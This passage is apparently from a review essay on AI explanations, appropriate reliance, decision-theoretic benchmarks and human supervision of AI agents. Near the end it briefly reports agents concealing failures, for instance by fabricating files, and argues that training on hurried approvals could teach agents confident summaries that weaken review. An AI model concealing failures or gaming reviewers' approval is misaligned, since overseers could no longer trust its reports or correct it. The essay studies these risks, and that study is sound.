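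On logic questions, people were significantly more accurate with the language model's reasons than with any other kind of support. The experts' reasons raised accuracy by seven points over the answer alone, but the paper doesn't report that gain as significant, so the older result may still hold for the older explanations. Only the group with the language model's reasons beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. This doesn't prove complementary performance, because nobody answered the logic questions without AI. However, people who saw only the AI's answers were much less accurate than this group, so it would be surprising if people alone could match it.

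The verifiability account fits part of this. Readers can check a written argument about a logic question against the question's wording, but to check one about a puzzle, they have to translate sentences back into shapes. The account doesn't explain why the experts' arguments about the same logic questions helped less. Participants rated those arguments as less clear (3.70 out of 5, against 4.40), so an argument may be too hard to follow even when people could in principle check it.

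The difference between tasks may have other causes. The written reasons came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and from ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions. The probabilities were also less informative on the logic questions, where ChatGPT-5 was often almost certain of wrong answers. The groups were small, and on the puzzles the difference between them in correcting wrong answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

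### Evidence next to the explanation

Readers can check an argument about a puzzle against the puzzle itself, but they need outside evidence to check most factual claims. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people recruited online to review a language model's verdicts on eight claims. One claim was that a windmill could "never generate as much energy as was invested in building it". The model was wrong about half of the claims. People could use each verdict or choose to do more research.

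Everyone saw the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents the model had used. One group saw nothing else. A second group also read reasons for the verdict. For the windmill, these included a quotation from one document saying that a good site could repay the energy "in three years or less". A third group read reasons for the model's certainty, such as a conflict between the documents.

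| Participants saw | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Sensitivity d' | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| + reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| + reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 0.05 |

The last two columns are rough estimates from the group averages and count choosing to do more research as a rejection. All three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The type of explanation didn't significantly affect how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but people who had read reasons rated the explanations as more helpful.

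Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents kept the written reasons from increasing overreliance. This is plausible because participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. The results also suggest that written reasons can replace some of the reading. In the groups given reasons, 55% to 57% of people opened every document, compared with 83% in the group without reasons, and their decisions were about as good.

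The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to guess the source anyway, and a few trusted documents more when they contained statistics. People checking a chatbot's sources at home would also have to judge how reliable those sources are, so they might do worse than the participants.

### Getting people to look

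A verifiable explanation only helps people who look at it. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies, people followed between 10% and 28% of the links to sources they were given. In their own study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The documents were one click away in the same window, which probably helped.

The task also encouraged people to read the documents. In a pilot, they spent so long reading that they ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. An employee who has to review a hundred verdicts in a morning may open fewer documents.

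Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people who made decisions about nutrition. In one, people had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. In another, they had to wait for the AI's answer, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations.

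Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so an employer who introduced such a design might see the least benefit among people who most need prompting to think. Fok and Weld add that the extra accuracy takes more time and effort.

Later evidence suggests that answering before seeing the AI's answer isn't enough if the explanation is hard to use. In Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle experiment, people answered first, and their answer differed from the AI's in 206 cases. When the AI was wrong, people had the correct answer 33.7% of the time after seeing the AI's answer, and just as often after reading the explanation. When the AI was right, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0% after they read the explanation. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

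Some researchers would rather not show people a recommendation at all. In a design called evaluative AI, the system presents evidence for and against each option, and the person weighs it. This may prevent people from fixing on the AI's suggestion, but it leaves them more of the work.

### What the person already knows

In the 2024 meta-analysis, the result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, adding the AI improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone.

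Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), which used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

One hypothesis is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This makes sense for the hotel reviews, because someone who is right 55% of the time has almost no basis for checking the AI's answer, and most of her changes to it will be guesses. Part of the pattern is also arithmetic, because the more accurate the AI is, the more likely any given change is to replace a right answer.

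When a task is hard, people save more effort by checking an explanation than by doing the task, as in the mazes. But if it is so hard that they can't follow the explanation either, they can only trust the explanation or ignore it. For their experiment with 100 people, Cohen and colleagues chose difficult puzzles, including ones that most people in the first experiment had got wrong. People without AI were right 24.6% of the time, while every group with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, close to what they would have got by copying the AI. Explanations probably help most on tasks that are hard to do but easy to check, and people who know less than the model may find few such tasks.

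People also need knowledge to replace an answer they have rejected. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, labelling images from 1,000 categories. An AI gives the right label only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell whether it is right. When it is wrong, they label the image themselves. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, Avery's accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. In a study that counted only correct final answers, the explanations would seem to work much better for Avery, even though Blake rejected wrong labels just as reliably. If Blake could send the image to a colleague instead of labelling it, the difference might disappear.

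Letting a program decide who answers can avoid the problem that people poorly judge when to trust themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a system by Hemmer and colleagues (2023) that classified an image itself if it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and otherwise passed the image to a person. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI and 67% for people. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on puzzles would have been 69.5% if people's answers had counted only when the AI's two best options had similar probabilities, compared with 60.5% when the same people decided for themselves. Because this calculation used existing answers, the rule still needs a test with new participants.

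### When reasons mislead

An AI that explains its answers will also explain its wrong ones. On the visual puzzles, people who read the language model's reasons corrected only 16.2% of its mistakes. Similarly, screeners in the innovation contest followed advice more often when it came with reasons they had little way to check.

Explanations can do harm even when the advice is right. Spitzer and colleagues asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Some had no AI, some saw only its advice, and others saw the advice with either a correct or an incorrect explanation. The researchers focused mainly on correct advice with an incorrect explanation, such as the right style with the wrong reasons for recognising it. People who received incorrect explanations did worse both with the AI and afterwards on their own, and their accounts of how they chose were more often flawed.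 The researchers call this the misinformation effect, a term borrowed from memory research.

A study that measured only whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice would miss this kind of harm. A person who accepts the AI's advice when it correctly names a building's style has relied on the AI appropriately, but she may have learned a false rule that she will apply to the next building. If she later has to check the AI's work, the rule could lead her to reject right answers and accept wrong ones. The experiment didn't test whether this happens or how long such beliefs would last in ordinary work.

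Beginners are probably most at risk of being misled. Spitzer and colleagues cite a study of bird classification in which incorrect explanations misled people who knew little about birds. In another study, people who had worked with an AI that gave faulty medical diagnoses later made the same errors themselves. An experienced architect would presumably notice if an explanation confused two styles, but the 160-person experiment did not include a group of experts to test this.

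People can also respond to features of an explanation that have little to do with whether the answer is wrong. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), people reviewed an AI's guesses about occupations from short biographies, with the words that influenced each guess highlighted. The explanations didn't help people tell right guesses from wrong ones. People overrode more of the guesses that matched gender stereotypes when gendered words were highlighted, and accepted more stereotyped errors when the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job.

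The participants had good reason to distrust a model that used "she" to guess someone's job. But a model can also infer gender from words that seem relevant to the work, and highlighting those words looks harmless. A company could therefore change how often reviewers override its model by highlighting different words, without changing any of the model's decisions.

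## How much could an explanation help at best?

If people do no better with an explanation than without it, they may have ignored or misread it. It's also possible that nobody could have done better, because people were already using all the useful information in the case. A designer would redesign an explanation that people had misread, but drop one that couldn't have helped. Most experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they measure only what people did.

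In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025, revised 2026), Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose a benchmark from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. They calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the information people had, and compare people's results with that benchmark.

### An ideal decision-maker

The calculation starts with a decision task. The task consists of the possible states of the world, the actions a person can take, a utility that scores each action in each state, and a prior, the probability of each state before anyone looks at the case. The researchers also need data on how often each state occurs with each signal. A signal is anything the person sees, including the facts of the case, the AI's output and the explanation.

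In an invented example, an analyst can approve or decline each of 1,000 purchases, 150 of which are fraudulent. She sees only whether the two addresses match and whether the account is old or new.

| Addresses | Account | Purchases | Fraudulent | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Old | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Match | New | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Differ | Old | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Differ | New | 100 | 70 | 70% |

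The utility is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, so the average score is accuracy. Someone who knows only that 15% of purchases are fraudulent does best by approving them all, which scores 85%. The ideal agent knows the whole table, sees both facts about each purchase, and takes the better action in each row. It declines only purchases from new accounts with different addresses, which gives 480 + 180 + 160 + 70 = 890 correct decisions, or 89%. This score is the rational benchmark, the highest average that anyone who sees only these two facts can achieve.

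In symbols, the benchmark for a set of signals V is:

R(V) = average over signals v of [highest expected utility of any action, given v]

The benchmark depends on the utility. If a missed fraud costs 5 and a wrongly declined purchase costs 1, the ideal agent declines whenever the chance of fraud is above one in six. She also declines purchases from old accounts with different addresses. Her decisions cost 390, compared with 750 for approving everything.

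### Why the ideal agent doesn't need an explanation

Suppose an AI flags the purchases in the last row as fraud and highlights whichever fact influenced each output most. The ideal agent already sees both facts and the output. Every purchase in a row gets the same output and the same highlight, so the agent can't use the highlight to tell the riskier purchases in that row from the safer ones. Its best action in each row doesn't change, and its score stays at 89%.

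Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove this in general as their Proposition 1. If a program computes the explanation only from the input and the output, then:

R(input, output, explanation) = R(input, output)

The proof uses a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. A signal produced from another signal, without looking at the truth, can't support better decisions than the original. By the same reasoning, the AI's output adds nothing for an ideal agent who has the full input. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, noted in passing that explanations wouldn't change a rational agent's action.

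Such explanations can therefore help only by making information easier for people to use. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe several ways in which people may fail to use it well. A misinformed person perceives the facts inaccurately, as an analyst might when there are 111 features to consider, and a short list of features may help her see them more accurately. A misoptimising person knows the odds but sometimes chooses badly, perhaps because she is in a hurry. She can use an explanation to judge whether the output is likely to be right, for example by checking whether it highlights the facts she would have considered important. An uninformed person doesn't know how the facts or the AI's outputs relate to the truth. She has no basis for judging the explanation, so to help her it would have to include something like the probability that the AI is right.

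Proposition 1 shows where the benefit of an explanation has to come from, but it can't show which explanations are good. For example, an AI that marks a route through a maze computes the route from the maze itself, so an ideal agent, who can solve any maze instantly, gains nothing from the marked route. Yet marked routes are among the few explanations that have clearly helped people.

### When the proposition doesn't apply

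Proposition 1 assumes that the person has all the information that went into the explanation. If the model has data on the card's use at other shops and the analyst doesn't, an explanation that mentions purchases in three countries on the same day gives even an ideal agent new information. So does a quotation from a document that the reader didn't have.

The ideal agent also knows how the signals relate to the truth, whereas an analyst has never seen the table above. If the screen showed that 70% of similar purchases had turned out to be fraudulent, the ideal agent would learn nothing, but the analyst might learn more than from any list of features.

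People can also have information that the model lacks. An analyst who has just phoned the cardholder may score above 89%, because that benchmark is based on two facts and the analyst has a third.

### Three values of an explanation

The behavioural value of an explanation is the gain that an experiment measures when people see it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman compare it with two values that researchers can calculate before they show anyone an explanation:

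theoretical value = R(input) − R(no signals)

value beyond what people already use = R(person's decision, input) − R(person's decision)

The theoretical value is the most an ideal agent could gain from the facts of the case. The formula leaves out the explanation because an ideal agent who has the input gains nothing more from an explanation. An explanation might still help people use the input better, and the theoretical value is the most they could gain that way. In the fraud example, it is 89 − 85, or 4 points.

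The second quantity takes into account what people already know. The researchers assume that any information people use will show up in their decisions. They then work out how well an ideal agent would do if she saw only a person's decision on each case, and how much better she would do if she also saw the facts.

Suppose one analyst, Mira, declines every purchase with different addresses, regardless of the account's age. Another analyst, Paul, declines a purchase only if the addresses are different and the account is new.

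| | Mira | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's own accuracy | 77% | 89% |
| Ideal agent who sees only the analyst's decisions | 85% | 89% |
| Ideal agent who sees the decisions and both facts | 89% | 89% |
| Value beyond what the analyst already uses | 4 points | 0 points |

No explanation based on these two facts could make Paul more accurate, so if he scores 89% with and without one, the explanation may still be perfectly clear. If Mira goes from 77% to 78%, she has missed most of what she could have gained, and a better display or some training might help her.

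Mira could gain 12 points, three times the theoretical value. Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that this can happen when people without an explanation do worse than they would by always taking the same action. Mira would score 85% if she approved everything, so an explanation that only stopped her from declining purchases would be worth 8 points. A large behavioural value therefore doesn't prove that people have learned to tell good cases from bad ones.

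In an example with real house prices, knowing a home's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material reduces an ideal agent's average error in estimating the price by 24.2 percentage points, compared with knowing only the general range of prices. If the agent also has a person's estimate, the same facts reduce the error by only 9 points, because the person has already used much of the information in them.

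*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the related point that an AI model itself can be valuable to a beginner but add almost nothing to what an expert knows. Making the model more accurate may not help the expert either, if the improvement comes from information she already has. This would fit Amarasinghe and colleagues' suspicion that the fraud model had picked up the same signals as the analysts.

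People can also fail to use an AI's information when they have plenty to gain from it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed existing data on 5,524 people who judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the information the researchers considered. Decisions people made on their own contained about 15%, and decisions people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%.

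### Fake hotel reviews

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied their framework to two earlier experiments. In one, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the reviews were fake, and a simple linear model labelled 87% of all the reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews.

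| Shown with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Model's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and heat map of influential words | 72.5% |
| Label and statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

An ideal agent could score at least 87% by always following the label, which is 25 points more than people scored when they saw the label. In the re-analysis, explanations had a behavioural value of about 7 to 10 points. But highlighting random words also added about 7 points, so most of the gain may not have depended on what the explanations contained.

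The gain in Lai and Tan's study seems to have come mainly from people following the model more often. People with the heat map followed the model's label 78.7% of the time. If they had followed it equally often whether it was right or wrong, they would have scored 0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13%, or about 71.2%. They actually scored 72.5%, which implies that they accepted about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones, so they noticed the model's mistakes hardly better than chance. The heat map apparently worked much like the sentence about the model's accuracy. Even a false statement that the model was only 50% accurate made people follow it more than no statement did.

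This is a real benefit under the re-analysis's utility, which counts correct answers. The model was far better than the participants at spotting fakes, so they were right to follow it more. But someone whose job was to find the model's mistakes would have gained almost nothing from the same heat map. The framework can represent that job only if the researchers choose a utility that gives more weight to missed errors.

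People did follow the label significantly more often with the real heat map than with random highlights (78.7% against 73.4%). Guo, Ustun and Hullman also had to recreate the explanations from Lai and Tan's description, because the published data didn't include the ones participants saw.

### Reviews that people can already read

The other re-analysis used the sentiment task from Bansal and colleagues' 2021 experiment, in which explanations had not clearly helped people more than the AI's answer and confidence alone. The explanations were highlights in the review, some chosen by experts and the rest by the model. The model's highlights supported its preferred answer, both answers, or one or both depending on how confident it was.

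Guo, Ustun and Hullman found that an explanation could add almost nothing, presumably because readers can usually tell from a review whether the writer liked the product, and need no help finding the words that show it. The original result is therefore weak evidence about explanations in general, since even a very good one would probably have made no measurable difference.

The same may be true of other experiments behind the disappointing averages in the meta-analyses. Researchers could avoid such tasks by doing this calculation before recruiting anyone, and readers could better interpret a finding of no effect if they saw the calculation's result next to it.

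### Pointing to what people miss

Guo and colleagues based a new explanation on the value that information adds beyond what people already use. It shows ordinary SHAP values and highlights the features that carry information people tend not to use. To find these features, they first collected price estimates from people working alone and compared them with the true prices.

They then tested it with 421 people who estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with a model's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house by renaming the year of remodelling "Feature X" and the rating of materials "Feature Y" and altering their scales. One model used all six facts, with some noise added, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The two were about equally accurate, but the six-fact model's predictions gave people more information that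 they didn't already have.

With the six-fact model, people's average error fell by 6.94 percentage points when they saw the highlights along with ordinary SHAP values, by 5.88 points with SHAP values alone, and by 5.96 points with no explanation. Ordinary SHAP values brought no benefit, and adding the highlights reduced error by roughly one more point. With the four-fact model, error fell by only 5.31 points with the highlights, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three displays, so the highlights may have done some harm.

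This result supports the idea that explanations help when they direct people to information they aren't using. But the researchers deliberately disguised two facts so that people would miss them, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. In real workplaces, it may be harder to find out what information professionals are missing.

### An audit without people

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also tried their framework on a small alignment audit, in which the auditor has to find out whether training has given a model a harmful tendency. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, one of the two models, picked at random, wrote a continuation. The task was to judge from the comment and the continuation whether the model was toxic.

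The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable idea. The language model Qwen3-14B wrote a short description of each pattern, based on texts that strongly activated it. For each case, the display showed one to five of the most important patterns.

No people took part. Qwen3-14B wrote the descriptions and also made the judgments that stood in for human decisions, both with and without them. Any difference between the two conditions is therefore an effect on Qwen3-14B. A human auditor might find the descriptions too vague to use, or might notice things in the continuation that the model missed.

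Even as a test of a language model, the comparison has a flaw. The printed instructions call the judge a "model security analyst" in the condition with descriptions but give it no role in the other condition. That role may well make a language model quicker to call something toxic, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the descriptions from the effect of the role.

Evidence on whether language models can replace participants in such studies is mixed. *ConSim* (2025), which used models to test another type of explanation, treats its results as an approximation that can justify a later study with people. It cites work by De Bona and colleagues in which simulated and real users tended to lead to the same conclusions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) objects that this work covered only one study in one domain, and compares 14 models with human results from five studies. *Lost in Simulation*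 (2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who asked an AI agent to carry out tasks, and judged the simulated users unreliable. Auditors have a different role from these users, but the result is still a reason to repeat the toxicity audit with people before drawing conclusions about human auditors.

### Is verification necessary?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman disagree with Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In Guo et al.'s framework, only an uninformed person needs an explanation that directly carries information about the truth. Someone with some knowledge of the task can benefit from a list of features, depending on how the list fits with what she knows and what kind of mistakes she makes.

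Suppose, for example, that the AI's list includes an old account as a reason to approve a purchase, and this reminds Mira that account age matters. She starts approving purchases from old accounts even if the addresses differ, and her accuracy rises from 77% to 89%. But she hasn't verified any purchases, and 40 of the 200 that she now approves are fraudulent.

Fok and Weld's defenders can fairly reply that the claim is about complementary performance, so examples of people who improve without outperforming the AI don't refute it. Mira's 89% only matches the AI's score in this example, and the merchant could have got the same decisions without her. Lai and Tan's participants also improved with explanations but remained well below the model's 87%.

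Defenders can also point out that Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree and accept that people need some knowledge of the task to check anything. A list that helps an analyst estimate whether an output is right could then count as partial verification. This makes the two views more compatible but weakens Fok and Weld's account, because if any explanation that improves someone's judgment counts as verifiable to some degree, the account no longer predicts which explanations will help.

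The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Guo, Ustun and Hullman show that an explanation can improve decisions without helping people check the AI's answer, but not that ordinary explanations often do so. Verifiability is probably still the better guide for a designer who wants people to outperform the AI, because it is a feature of the explanation that she can change. An experiment would count against it only if an explanation that people can't use to check the answer enabled a person and an AI together to do better than either alone.

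### What the calculation needs

The benchmark requires enough cases with known answers to estimate how often each signal occurs with each state. This is feasible for hotel reviews or past card transactions, but much harder for a new kind of work or a long written answer that is partly right. Guo, Ustun and Hullman acknowledge that past data may be a poor guide to some decisions, such as which unusual start-up to invest in.

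Someone also has to state the utility, and the choice can be contentious. In the researchers' medical example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. An unnecessary biopsy scores −100, a biopsy that finds disease scores 0, and no biopsy scores −10, whether or not the patient is ill. With these scores, the doctor should perform the biopsy only if she is more than 90% sure of disease, and missing a tumour is no worse than leaving a healthy patient alone. Many doctors would object, and stating the scores explicitly lets them see what they disagree with.

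If nobody can agree on a utility, researchers can calculate the value for many. In a choice between two actions, the utility determines the probability at which the person should switch from one to the other. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest testing every switching point and reporting the lowest value. That may be too strict. In the fraud example, an analyst who should decline only when fraud is more than 80% likely would never decline anything, so the lowest value is zero. Reporting the values for a range of plausible costs would probably be more useful to the merchant.

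Text and images are harder to handle because each example may appear only once in the data. An "ideal" agent could then score 100% by memorising which reviews are fake, but that score wouldn't show how well it could judge new reviews. The researchers therefore group similar texts and let the agent see only which group a review belongs to. They choose the highest-scoring grouping whose score drops by no more than about one percentage point on held-out test data.

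People who read the full text may notice details that are lost when texts are grouped. Guo, Ustun and Hullman warn that the benchmark is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper limit on what people can achieve. They recommend showing participants the same simplified signals as the ideal agent. In both re-analysed experiments, however, people had read the full reviews. The finding that almost nothing could be added to their sentiment judgments is therefore an estimate based on grouped texts, and a detail lost in the grouping could still have helped someone.

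## What must change in a study when the person supervises instead of deciding?

In nearly all the experiments so far, people decide a case with AI advice. An engineer who reviews an agent's repair differs from them in what she judges, whether she could do the work herself, which actions she can take, how rare and serious the errors are, how long she has to stay alert, and where the explanation comes from. On each point, these experiments can still show something about her, but less than their results first suggest.

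### One case or forty steps

A fraud analyst judges one purchase at a time from a single screen, but the engineer may have to judge several hundred changed lines of code, along with a trace of how the agent produced them. Such a trace can include the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose, the settings it passed to them and its messages to other agents (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). An agent can produce the code and the trace faster than a person can read them.

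Suppose an agent attempts a repair in 40 steps and makes one serious mistake. The repair is wrong, but 39 of the steps are fine, so an engineer who reads the whole trace faces an error rate of 2.5% within a single output. Decision-support experiments can show whether an explanation helps her judge a step she is already looking at, such as a command the agent asks permission to run, but not whether she would pick the right step out of 40 or notice that 40 sensible steps add up to the wrong repair. Approving a whole model is harder still, because most of the outputs her decision covers don't exist yet.

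### Could she have done the work herself?

The fraud analysts were right about 77% of the time without the model, so they could compare its score with their own judgment. Results like theirs should apply fairly well to supervisors who know the work, such as a senior engineer checking a routine change, but they are much weaker evidence about supervisors who couldn't have produced the answer themselves.

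*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants that install a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for a task, then ask a human to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That is too pessimistic for work that is easier to check than to do, such as finding a route through a maze, but a lot of work isn't easier to check.

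Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to monitor automated plants had previously run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Similarly, engineers who learned to program without agents may review code better than their successors will, and an experiment on today's engineers wouldn't reveal that difference. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI erodes the skills it requires. They cite users' own reports, early studies of how people think when they work with AI, and research on older kinds of automation. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that judging a page of results is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. That is a good reason to think the task is hard, but not to think that people get worse at it. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to test the same reviewers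 over months.

### Veto, escalation and the stop button

In most of the experiments, participants gave an answer and moved on to the next question. A supervisor also has to act in time. If an engineer recognises a harmful command only after the agent has used it to delete customer records, her judgment is correct but too late to prevent the deletion. Decision-support experiments show whether people can tell right outputs from wrong ones, a skill she needs whatever action she takes. They don't show whether she would stop the agent soon enough, pass the right cases to a colleague, or deal with the work left half-finished after she stops the agent.

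Taking over is difficult for people who haven't been involved. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manual plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over from a machine quickly has no such time and acts on very little information. A supervision study should therefore let reviewers finish the job after they reject an output, and score both the decision and the final state of the work. It also needs to record the time and effort each escalation takes.

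Agents often ask for permission many times during one job. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A study participant who is paid to answer 20 questions probably hasn't developed this fatigue.

### Rare and expensive errors

The AI misjudged a quarter of the meals in one earlier experiment and half of the claims in another. Few companies would keep using an agent that failed so often at routine work.

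Psychologists have studied how people search for rare targets, mostly using images like those that airport screeners and radiologists check. In both jobs, the real rate of targets is well below 1%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which people's miss rate quadrupled when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer.

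*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people who seldom meet a target report fewer real targets, raise fewer false alarms and decide faster that nothing is there. Much of this is a change in their threshold for reporting a target. But searchers also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, so they collect less evidence and their sensitivity may fall as well. Researchers who measure sensitivity in a study with many AI errors may therefore be unable to use it to predict what would happen with few.

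A decision-support study in which half of the outputs are wrong can therefore still show that people can recognise certain errors with an explanation. But its hit rate, the share of errors people catch, will probably be higher than in a workplace where errors are rare. The size of the difference is unclear, because code and reports differ from X-ray images and these search experiments didn't test explanations.

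The severity of errors is easier to adjust for, though only partly. Researchers can rescore old decisions with a missed error counting 100 times as much as a false alarm. But they can't tell from those decisions what participants would have done if a miss had really been that serious. Most people would presumably have checked more.

### Staying alert when nothing goes wrong

Bainbridge drew on laboratory research from around 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concluded that people can't monitor for unlikely faults and that an alarm must do it, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A compulsory comment box on every approval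 might well fail in the same way. In a later review that borrows her title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch considers the problems still unresolved.

Later researchers called the loss of attention complacency. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review describes complacency as people giving less attention to what a machine is handling. If so, even a clear explanation can fail because nobody reads it closely.

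The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to every kind of supervision. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, whereas a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. When an engineer watches an agent work, her task is closer to the one in the vigilance experiments. If she reviews the finished code instead, it stays on her screen, so the research on rare targets is a better guide.

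*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tracked people's attention from one piece of agent work to the next. In the experiment, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it was wrong and failed the automatic checks, with a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it was wrong but passed the checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions.

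People fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the 11 cases came from only six people. Across the whole experiment, people caught about the same share of hidden defects before seeing a visible failure (39%) as after (40%). The finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it. If it holds, a failure makes people careful for roughly one task, and people in an experiment with a wrong answer every few questions would stay careful throughout. Decision-support experiments mostly show how explanations affect people who are still paying attention.

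### Explanations from a system that learns from approval

LIME and SHAP compute their lists by a fixed procedure, and analysts' approval doesn't change the next list. But developers commonly train language models on people's ratings, so the people a written explanation is meant to help may also have shaped it.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a tired reviewer who approves work quickly because the summary sounds confident. If the developer counts her approval as success and trains the agent on it, the next version will tend to produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careful review less likely. Mitchell and colleagues argue this from incentives and don't measure the feedback loop in a working system, but they cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files.

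An experiment with SHAP lists can still show how people use information that nobody has tuned to please them, and one with a language model's reasons shows how people respond to that version of the model. Neither shows what would happen after another year of training on approvals. Researchers testing explanations for supervision should use explanations from the version that people will supervise, including those it gives for its wrong outputs, and repeat the test after major updates.

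### What the EU asks of overseers

The oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
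- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on AI outputs
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control.

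Explanations fall under the article's item on interpretation. The article doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch, or require evidence that an explanation helps them catch any. Its list is still a useful guide for a study, because it covers monitoring, overriding and stopping, whereas most explanation research has measured only whether people accept an output.

These duties don't apply yet. Under an amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that repairs an online shop's software would usually not count as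 high-risk.

### A design for supervision studies

Suppose a company wants to know whether summaries of an agent's trace help its engineers catch faulty repairs. Researchers could randomly assign the engineers to four groups.

| Arm | What the engineer gets | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | The changed code, the request and the usual testing tools | Baseline |
| Explanation | The same, with the summary | Effect of adding the summary |
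| Placebo | The same, with a text of equal length that only restates the request | Effect of having something extra to read |
| Second reviewer | The same as the baseline, with two engineers working separately | Another way to spend the time |

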